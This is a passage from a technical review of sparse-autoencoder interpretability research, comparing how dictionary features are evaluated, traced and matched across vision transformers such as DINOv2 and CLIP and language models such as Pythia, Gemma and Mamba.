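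Varma and colleagues then removed the five most active latents and measured how much the network's later representation changed. Its similarity to the original fell by 48% for registers and by 0.3% for high-norm patches. They take this as evidence that register features are about 150 times more important, but the two results come from different versions of DINOv2, one with registers and one without.

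Removing the five least active register latents caused a 47% drop, almost the same as removing the five most active. If "least active" means the least active of the six that were on, the two sets share four latents. If it means latents that were already off, removing them does nothing, and the reconstruction must have caused the drop. Stevens and colleagues added the reconstruction error back, but Varma and colleagues don't mention doing so.

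In another test, which didn't use the dictionary, they replaced one of the four registers with its average and the representation changed very little, but replacing two reduced similarity by about half. They conclude that the network can do without one register and that the large drop doesn't depend on what the removed latents mean. I think this is the better reading of the experiment, which shows that DINOv2 relies on its registers but not that the dictionary has found the features they hold.

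The study's results give little reason to train separate dictionaries. The dictionary trained on registers and patches together explained the most variance, 81%, and the specialised ones reconstructed the direction of their vectors less accurately.

### Tracing circuits

Researchers who study language models also use dictionaries to trace circuits, usually on short prompts, by following how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. A vision transformer may split an image into hundreds of patches, and a circuit with a separate node for every latent on every patch would be too large to read.

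The residual replacement model makes two simplifications. It averages each latent over all tokens, and it links latents in neighbouring layers of the residual stream without representing attention separately. For an earlier latent *u* and a later latent *d*, the strength of the link is approximately

*I*(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*′)

Here *m* is the score of the predicted class and *u*′ is the median activation of *u*. The product estimates how much *u* changes the class score through *d*. The method starts at the last layer, keeps the latents that matter most, and works backwards.

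In one example, latents for green appear first, then latents for round shapes and round fruit, and finally one for Granny Smith apples. To test such circuits, the study sets everything outside them to its median and measures how much of the class score remains:

| Circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Latents, standard method from language models | 65% | 59% | 51% |
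| Latents, full method | 94% | 85% | 82% |
| Neurons, full method | 61% | 43% | 32% |

The standard method worked to some extent, but most of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Latents also did much better than neurons. However, a circuit can include error nodes, which represent what a dictionary failed to reconstruct, so a high score doesn't mean that readable latents explain everything.

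The individual links are less convincing than the totals. Removing a circuit's latents in one layer reduced its later latents by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. The circuits can still help identify misleading cues, such as a graffiti latent that the class "freight car" relied on. Removing one such latent for each of seven classes made the network better at telling the real object from the misleading cue (0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect) and barely changed overall accuracy.

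Researchers can therefore trace circuits in vision transformers, but in less detail than in language models. The circuits don't show where in the image information came from, because they average over patches, or how it moved between patches, because they leave out attention.

### The choices side by side

| Choice | Language models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and layers | Text tokens; Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer; GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, every layer | Patch, CLS or both; CLIP ViT-B/32, every layer; CLIP ViT-B/16, layer 11 |
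| Number of latents | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer: 1 to 34 million; GPT-4, one layer: 16 million | CLIP ViT-B/32, each layer: 49,152; CLIP ViT-B/16, layer 11: 24,576 |
| Training vectors | GPT-4, one layer: 40 billion | CLIP ViT-B/32, each layer: about 60 million, or 1.2 million for CLS only; CLIP ViT-B/16, layer 11: 100 million |
| L0 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer: under 300; GPT-2 Small, residual stream: 12–74 | CLIP ViT-B/32, layer 11: 1,405 (L1) or 64 (TopK); DINOv2-small, layer 8: 6 |
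| Variance explained | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer: at least 65% | CLIP ViT-B/32, layer 11: 98% (L1) or 78% (TopK); DINOv2-small with registers, layer 8: 81% |
| Dead latents | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer: 2% of 1 million, 65% of 34 million; GPT-4, one layer: 7% | CLIP ViT-B/32, all tokens, layer 11: 0.01% (L1); CLS only: 95% in layer 1, 2% in layer 11 (TopK) |

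## Do vision dictionaries pass the tests used for language?

Vision dictionaries mostly pass the main language tests, which researchers have adapted to images, but these tests are not very demanding. On some of them, dictionaries that have learned little or nothing score nearly as well. The best evidence for vision comes from a newer test, in which researchers change one thing in a picture and check whether the right latents respond.

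### Scoring a latent by its description

Nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Bills and colleagues introduced the automated interpretability score in 2023, for the neurons of language models. It works in three steps:

1. An explainer model sees pieces of text with the latent's activation on each token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It writes a short description of what the latent responds to.
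2. A simulator model gets this description and some new text, and predicts the latent's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the description was no help.

In a common version of this test, half of the new texts activate the latent strongly and the other half are chosen at random. A description can therefore score fairly well just by separating the two halves.

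Later versions of the test use an easier task, such as predicting whether a text activates the latent at all, and report how often the model is right. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 but a correlation of 0, so these scores aren't comparable with the correlations from the earlier version.

### From tokens to patches

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the correlation version to images. They divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid, and the vision-language model LLaVA describes the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares. They also average the latent's activations within each square. The rest works as it does for text. The language model Gemma reads the captions and activations for five strongly activating pictures and writes a description of the latent. It then predicts the activations for the 160 squares of ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random.

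A description can score well even if it misses part of what a latent responds to. The description "green vegetation" scored 0.76 for one latent in a dictionary for bird photographs. Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several squares where the real activation was 5, and 0 for squares where it was 1 or 2, but the score is a correlation, which ignores such differences in scale. More seriously, one of the example squares showed blue sky and had an activation of 6, as high as a square showing a leaf.

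Chiaburu and colleagues tested every combination of three encoders, three datasets and three kinds of autoencoder. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. The datasets were bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and the Caltech 101 collection of objects. The autoencoders were the standard L1 design, the TopK design and the matching-pursuit design of Costa and colleagues, which picks one direction at a time. Every dictionary had 12,288 latents and explained at least 89% of the variance.

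| Autoencoder | Latents active per patch | Average score | Range over nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | about 6,100 | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

TopK, a popular design in language research, did poorly in this comparison, but it had 2,400 active latents, while a TopK dictionary for text usually has fewer than 300. The matching-pursuit design may have led because it had far fewer active latents. The number of active latents can't fully explain the results, though, because the standard autoencoders had the most and still beat TopK.

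These averages also cover only 200 latents, because Chiaburu and colleagues left out those that rarely fired and scored the ones with the highest average activation. The test therefore mostly misses rare features, which are the most likely to be in superposition.

As a comparison with human judgement, 16 participants described two latents, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations, working from the pictures instead of captions. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with theirs at *r* = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma also did better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The captions evidently keep enough detail to recognise branches and water. But both latents were easy to name, so we still don't know whether people would find a low-scoring latent hard to understand.

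### Comparing images with text and proteins

Gemma models with 12 or 26 billion parameters gave average scores of 0.33 to 0.35 in one setting, which used a standard autoencoder for DINOv2 and bird photographs. The smallest model gave 0.20, and shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero. For comparison, Chiaburu and colleagues cite scores of roughly 0.15 for a language model and 0.66 for a model of protein sequences.

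The gap between the image and text scores may partly reflect differences in the scoring models and the layers tested, so it does not show that image latents are twice as readable as text latents. The text study used GPT-4 as explainer and GPT-3.5 as simulator, while the protein study used Claude 3.5. The text figure also comes from the last layer of a small language model, and earlier layers tend to score higher. In DINOv2, for example, a middle layer scored 0.40 and the last scored 0.35.

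The captions make the comparison less reliable, and it is hard to predict whether they raise or lower the score. They leave out visual detail, which should lower it. But they also reduce a picture to a few generic words about texture and colour, which may make it easy to predict a latent that tracks something equally generic.

The image dictionaries in this comparison were hardly sparse. About half of their latents were active on a typical patch, so about 6,100 latents were used to represent a vector of 384 numbers. The layer's own coordinates scored 0.28 without an autoencoder, so the dictionary added about 0.07.

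### Scoring a latent by its images

Another way to test a latent is to ask whether the pictures that activate it look alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this into the monosemanticity score, which needs no description:

MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images *n* and *m*. *a*ₙ is the latent's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images' vectors in a separate network, usually DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of image pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly.

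People's judgments largely agree with the score. In 1,000 questions, participants saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single thing. They picked the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

Dictionary latents also score much higher than the original coordinates. In the last layer of CLIP, the best coordinate scored 0.01. The best latent scored 0.82 in a Matryoshka dictionary with no more latents than the layer has dimensions, and 1.00 in one 64 times as large. About 90% of the latents in the smaller dictionary scored higher than the original coordinates.

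The top scores are less impressive than they look because a larger dictionary has more chances to contain one high-scoring latent, and a latent that fires on only two nearly identical pictures would score close to 1. Pach and colleagues found that scores across the whole dictionary improved up to an expansion factor of 4 and then declined.

The rescaling also biases the comparison with coordinates. A coordinate can be positive or negative, so an ordinary picture falls near the middle of its range and gets a substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of all pictures, even if the coordinate's top images look alike. A latent that is off for most pictures gives them no weight, so sparse units have an advantage whether or not they have learned anything.

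Chiaburu and colleagues also used the score, but their formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the pairs' total weight. If a latent is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images, and these ten have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the original score is 0.9 but the modified one is 0.00008. If a latent is fully active on nearly every image, both formulas give about the average similarity of the images.

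The modified formula therefore gives higher scores to dense latents, which could explain why matching pursuit, the sparsest design, scored lowest in every setting. It could also explain why the values, which range from 0.0004 to 0.106, are so much lower than the roughly 0.1 to 0.6 that Chiaburu and colleagues quote from the original study.

This weakens one part of their main finding, that measures of interpretability don't agree. The monosemanticity score and the description score did not correlate across the 27 dictionaries, but they might have with the original formula. The finding for the other measures is unaffected. Only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those ran opposite to what the theory of sparse, nearly orthogonal features predicts.

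### Labelled concepts and edited pictures

A more direct test checks latents against labels people have already given to pictures. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled for attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 latents.

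For each label, they look for up to three latents that together mark the pictures with that label. They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pictures that have the label and the share of pictures with the label that are marked. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly, and one latent fires on 60 of them and on no other pictures. Its F1 is 0.75. If another latent adds 30 of the missing pictures and 10 wrong ones, the pair has an F1 of 0.9. A dictionary may split a concept between several latents, and allowing more than one per label consistently gave better matches.

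A good match could still be a coincidence. If most birds with striped bellies sit on branches, a latent for branches will match the label fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted, or a street scene without its umbrella. They then calculate

*T* = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in whether any latent matched to the new attribute is active, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 40% of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 30%, *T* is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. A latent for branches would not affect *T*, because the branch is in both pictures.

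The best dictionary sometimes differed between the two tests. For TopK on the bird pictures, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while *T* peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that might fit a label by accident. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, while the trend in language research is toward larger ones. However, they trained these dictionaries only on the small bird dataset, so larger ones might do better with more data.

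Vision and language dictionaries should be compared on the same test, but even a single paper may use a different test for each. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the language model Pythia-160M and the convolutional network ResNet-18. For Pythia, they scored descriptions of the latents and got accuracies of 72–80% with the standard training method. For ResNet-18, they measured how many of the images that most activated a latent came from the same class. Giving some coordinates more weight in training improved both scores, but the scores can't be compared to tell which network's dictionary was better. For ResNet-18, they also chose those weights using the measure they reported.

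Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used the same test for vision and language dictionaries. They trained dictionaries on vectors for pictures from ten ImageNet classes and for sentences from Yelp reviews, then measured how well one or more latents identified each class or star rating. Unlike Klotz and colleagues, they required all the chosen latents to be active at once.

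For tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose from 0.54 with one latent to 0.59 with three. The labels may explain why the image result is better, since a tench is easier to tell from a chain saw than a one-star review is from a two-star review. Results for images and reviews were otherwise similar. Denser dictionaries needed more latents per concept, and wider ones with the L1 penalty tended to need fewer. For 12 of the 15 labels, the best score came from a single TopK latent.

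Dictionary latents in a language model can fail to match even unambiguous labels. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 for latents that mark all tokens starting with a given letter. Only 5% of the latents they selected came close to doing this. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on a sample of held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Language dictionaries can therefore miss human concepts just as vision dictionaries do, and a test on a small sample can hide the problem in either kind of network.

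### Random dictionaries and random networks

The sceptics' main evidence comes from random controls. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They limited some of the autoencoders by fixing the decoder's directions at random values, fixing the encoder at random values, or letting the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start.

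They used four tests. Two are the variance explained and the accuracy of automatic descriptions. The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and reports its accuracy. The editing test copies some latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The results below are for Gemma:

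| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 = 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description accuracy (BatchTopK, L0 = 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 = 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

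The probing result is the most damaging, because completely random directions did as well as learned ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a given property by chance. But full training clearly beat entirely random directions or encoders on reconstruction and editing.

The near-random dictionaries came much closer, but they were less random than their name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with it. This is high for a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity close to zero. The encoder was also free to learn. These dictionaries may therefore have found rough versions of real features, which would make their good scores less surprising.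 Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a different control, in which the dictionary trains normally on a Pythia language model with random weights. In many settings, latents from these random models got description scores similar to those from trained models. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

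That last result suggests an explanation. A random transformer still gives each word its own vector, so a dictionary can find latents for single words, and these are easy to describe. Latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words throughout. A dictionary for a random network may therefore describe the network's input correctly, but the description score doesn't measure whether a latent reflects anything the network has learned.

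The same paper cites two language studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could separate trained from random one-layer transformers by their description scores. Karvonen and colleagues found much more structure with dictionaries from trained models of chess games than with those from random ones. The gap in Pythia was also larger for the smaller models.

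In vision, Klotz and colleagues compared their trained dictionaries for CLIP with an untrained TopK autoencoder and with random activations. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, barely differed. The untrained autoencoder scored even higher than the trained dictionaries on how well the latents preserve which images are similar. The match with human labels was clearly worse in both controls, and *T*, the score from the edited pictures, was almost zero.

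This is the best reply to the sceptics so far. Trained vision dictionaries respond to specific, known changes in a picture, and the controls don't. But the controls are untrained autoencoders, which are easier to outperform than an autoencoder that has learned everything except its directions. The obvious next step would be to test the near-random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues on the same edited pictures.

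A vision network with random weights is also a separate control from a random dictionary. Klindt and colleagues came close to running this control with an untrained ResNet50, but they didn't use a sparse autoencoder. The result for language may not carry over directly, because image patches have no fixed vocabulary. A random vision network has no equivalent of single words to pass on, although it could still pass on colour and brightness.

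### Simple probes and practical tasks

If a property is known in advance, a dictionary has to compete with a linear probe, which detects the property from all of a layer's activations and takes much less compute.

Sparse dictionaries have mostly not done well in language networks. Korznikov and colleagues cite a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that dictionaries generalise poorly across tasks. They also cite Wu and colleagues and Smith and colleagues for disappointing results in practical applications.

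The closest comparison for vision has a similar result. Klotz and colleagues trained a probe for each bird attribute, and it beat every dictionary by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which uses every coordinate and learns from labels how to weigh them. The dictionary learns without labels and may use at most three latents, each treated as either on or off. The information could be present in the dictionary but spread over more latents. Still, someone who only wants to detect striped bellies would do better with the probe. A dictionary is more likely to be useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

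The gap largely disappears when a classifier can use all the latents at once, as in the ImageNet tests of Olson and colleagues. But such classifiers also use labels, so they test how much information the dictionary keeps, not whether its individual latents are meaningful.

Dictionaries have done better at changing what a model does. Pach and colleagues used one to add concepts to LLaVA's answers or remove them, and compared it with a simpler method that uses the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The simpler method inserted the concept slightly more often but disrupted the rest of the answer more. The dictionary succeeded at both changing the concept and preserving the rest of the answer in 42% of insertions, against 36% for the simpler method, and in 53% of removals, against 33%. But the 100 target concepts came from the dictionary's own latents, which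 gives it an advantage. Someone targeting a different concept would first have to find a matching latent.

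## Do different networks yield the same features?

Different networks yield some of the same features, at least when they process the same kind of input. Dictionaries for two language models, or for two vision models, have many latents that respond to the same things. The number is harder to determine because the usual ways of comparing networks can make identical features look different. Even two dictionaries for the same network differ in many of their latents.

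### How packing lowers similarity scores

Researchers usually compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking whether their activation vectors have a similar structure. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes how similar a network's activation vectors are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities between the two networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related, and linear regression measures how well one network's activations predict the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* proves that all three measures depend on both which features a network has and how it packs them into neurons.

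Suppose two networks have the same *n* features, and let the vector *z* contain the strength of each feature on one input. A network with *m* neurons, where *m* is smaller than *n*, compresses them into

*y* = *Az*

The columns of the matrix *A* are the feature directions. For inputs *i* and *j*, the dot product of the activation vectors is

*y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ = *z*ᵢᵀ*A*ᵀ*Az*ⱼ = *z*ᵢᵀ*Gz*ⱼ

Here *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* is the Gram matrix, which lists the dot products between all pairs of feature directions. Its off-diagonal entries are the interference between features.

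If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the covariance between the two networks' dot products is Tr(*G*₁*G*₂). This is what one gets by multiplying the matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adding up the results. The RSA score is therefore

score = Tr(*G*₁*G*₂) / √(Tr(*G*₁²) Tr(*G*₂²))

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, with each treated as a list of numbers. Linear CKA gives the same result. The feature values have dropped out of the formula, leaving only the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change *G*, so rotation alone can't lower the score, but packing the features at different angles can.

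Now suppose the networks pack their features independently and at random, with every entry of *A*₁ and *A*₂ drawn from a normal distribution with variance one. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of *A*₂*A*₁ᵀ. There are *m*² entries, each the dot product of two unrelated lists of *n* numbers. Each has an expected square of *n*, so the total is *m*²*n*. For a single network, the corresponding sum is *mn*(*m* + *n* + 1), which is larger because it includes the dot product of each row with itself. The score is then about

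*m*²*n* / (*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)) = *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1)

or roughly *m*/*n* when there are far fewer neurons than features.

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, this comes to 100/1,101, or about 0.09, so two networks with exactly the same features would look almost unrelated. Linear regression gives a similar result, since 100 random directions capture only about a tenth of the variance in a 1,000-dimensional space.

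Both networks may have kept all their information. According to compressed sensing, a decoder can recover *k* active features out of *n* from *k* ln(*n*/*k*) neurons, up to a constant factor. With 16 of the 1,000 features active, that is about 66 neurons, fewer than the 100 available.

The score can even rank a pair of networks that shares fewer features above a pair that shares more. Suppose each network has 1,000 features. If two networks have 300 neurons each and share 800 features, the same calculation gives a score of 0.18. If they share all 1,000 features but one has 100 neurons instead of 300, the score is 0.14. Simulations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* produced the same kind of reversal.

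These numbers are close to a worst case, because two networks with similar training may pack their features in similar ways, and because the calculation ignores correlations between real features. Still, the result means a low score is poor evidence that two networks have different features.

### Comparing sparse codes instead

If the way features are packed into neurons is the problem, one can try to recover the features first and compare those. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* tests this on artificial data with 1,024 features. An autoencoder trained with the true feature values kept the regression score near 1 whenever the layer had enough neurons for recovery. Autoencoders trained only on the activations scored fairly close to that.

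This test was easy because each autoencoder had the correct number of latents, with the correct number active, and all the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders do much worse when some features are more common than others.

The same paper tests real activations from CLIP and DINO. For most pairs of layers, sparse codes from one layer predicted the other layer's CLS token better than the original activations did, though the paper shows only a scatter plot and no average. Part of the improvement may come from the training, because each pair of layers had a joint autoencoder that learned to predict each layer from the other as well as to reconstruct both.

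The 630 pairs of layers also seem to include many within a single network. There are 630 ways to choose two from 36 sets of activations, which would be 24 from CLIP and 12 from DINO if each network has 12 layers. In that case, only 288 pairs compare CLIP with DINO.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained a separate autoencoder for each network, so the training could not create agreement between them. Their main score is the average correlation between paired single units. Mixing features lowers this score. If one network has a neuron for a single feature, and the closest neuron in the other network mixes that feature equally with two more, the correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the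 best pairs have a correlation of only 0.5.

Longon and colleagues found that toy models trained from different seeds arranged the same features differently. Each model had 64 features to represent and 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and almost every neuron's best match in the other model scored below 0.5. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the agreement a lot with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron models had kept different features.

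Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Latents agreed better than neurons between the two networks in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that this middle layer's features are simple enough to need little disentangling, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefit. This would fit the many readable channels in InceptionV1.

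The improvements don't prove superposition, because rotating a network's features also lowers a score based on single units. The autoencoders also introduced errors. In linear regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, but latents predicted latents worse than neurons predicted neurons. Using a dictionary can therefore make agreement between networks either easier or harder to detect.

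### Two dictionaries for the same network

Dictionaries trained on two different networks are unlikely to agree more than two dictionaries trained on the same network, so agreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds is a useful ceiling. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this agreement for language models by training dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, first using the encoder directions and then using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

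By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, even though its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

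The upper limit on agreement depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Agreement fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. L1 dictionaries agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for GPT-2, but with smaller L1 dictionaries.

For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues used the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. They compared sparse autoencoders with convex NMF, an older method that also builds its dictionary from averages of the data. All the dictionaries in the table have 2,000 latents:

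| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between seeds | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.54 | 142 |
| JumpReLU | 90% | 0.54 | 128 |
| L1 | 84% | 0.71 | 87 |
| Archetypal (relaxed) | 89% | 0.93 | 6 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 7 |

Fel and colleagues estimate that two runs agree on only about half of their concepts, based on an average similarity of 0.54 for TopK. But that average could also mean that most directions have a moderately close partner, so it isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages.

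Their archetypal design builds the dictionary *D* from the centres of 32,000 clusters of real activations:

*D* = *WC* + Λ

The rows of *C* are the cluster centres. Each row of *W* holds the weights for one average, and Λ is the small deviation that the relaxed version allows. Training changes *W* and Λ but leaves *C* fixed.

This remedy raises agreement to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction, but some of the agreement may come from the starting point. In the code outline that Fel and colleagues published, *W* starts as an identity matrix, which places each latent at one cluster centre. Two runs that use the same centres in the same order would then start with identical dictionaries, whatever their seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites a study by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the method's stability to its starting point and to the score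 itself.

Stable rank is roughly the number of dimensions that a dictionary's directions mainly occupy. When thousands of directions crowd into a few dimensions, close pairs are more likely to occur by chance. The dictionaries in the table with low stable ranks are also the ones that agree best, so their scores could partly reflect this crowding.

Li compared what latents do instead of only where they point. Li removed one latent's contribution from every token in a layer of a vision transformer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the latent's partner in a dictionary trained from another seed. If the two changes are δ₁ and δ₂, the error is

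ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

Both sums run over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings:

| Network, layer and dictionary size | Latents active per token | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 20% | 12% |
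| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 79% | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched the latents with a dictionary of random directions. The passing pairs are therefore good evidence that training with different seeds can recover the same working parts of a network.

The similarity column uses nearly the same rule as Paulo and Belrose, whose 30–42% for language models falls within the range for vision. So these results give no sign that vision dictionaries are less stable than language ones, though Li's dictionaries were much smaller, used an L1 penalty and were trained on only 4,000 images. Longer training might improve agreement, as it did for language.

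No pair of latents whose directions had a similarity of 0.7 or less passed the test. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closer directions also failed. Two latents can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image.

Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures, at least for these dictionaries. Li tested this by replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. In the most stable setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852.

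### Language models from different families

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same feature in all four models. Because the models tokenize text differently, Ognev and colleagues first divided the text into spans that end at a token boundary in every model.

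The matching happens during training. Half the time, the four encoders jointly select which latents to activate. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model's encoder selects them for all four. Each model's latents must then reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

When latents were selected separately for each model after training, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The median latent's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models. This is 1.8 times the figure for separate dictionaries whose latents Ognev and colleagues paired after training, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 for the paired latents.

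The 0.44 may be more informative about the models themselves, because separate training can't create agreement, although differences between seeds probably lower it. Joint training directly encourages the models to use the same latents at similar strengths, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge.

They also checked whether the latents mean the same thing in each model, which the training doesn't optimise for. About 17% of latents had a description that clearly fitted at least one model. These descriptions transferred fairly well, with an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models. The latents' effects on the output agreed less, with a correlation of 0.48 between models, so two models may recognise the same thing but use it differently.

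Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. For Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks, the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own separate dictionary. An ordinary linear map into the frozen dictionary reached only 67%. Because the frozen dictionary couldn't adapt to the new model, this is better evidence of shared features than the original training, though the new encoder still learned to match the other models' feature selections.

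### A transformer and Mamba

Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention layers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared it with the transformer Pythia-160M. The two models are similar in size, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. Each layer of each model had its own L1 dictionary of 24,576 latents.

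For every Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues recorded the activations on a million tokens and looked for the Mamba latent with the highest correlation. They ran the same search on a Pythia model with a different training seed, and on a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia:

| Compared with the original Pythia dictionaries | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same model | 0.81 |
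| Pythia with another training seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the disagreement comes from retraining the dictionary. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba when they compared neurons instead of latents.

However, the search makes matches easier to find because several Pythia latents can match the same Mamba latent, and a latent can match one in any layer. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many candidates as it did with another Pythia. The comparison may therefore understate how much changing the architecture reduces the similarity between features.

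More than 30% of Pythia latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and the closest matches were mostly simple detectors for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Single-token latents also appear in untrained transformers, so some of the agreement may come from the shared vocabulary. A comparison with an untrained Mamba would show how much of it does.

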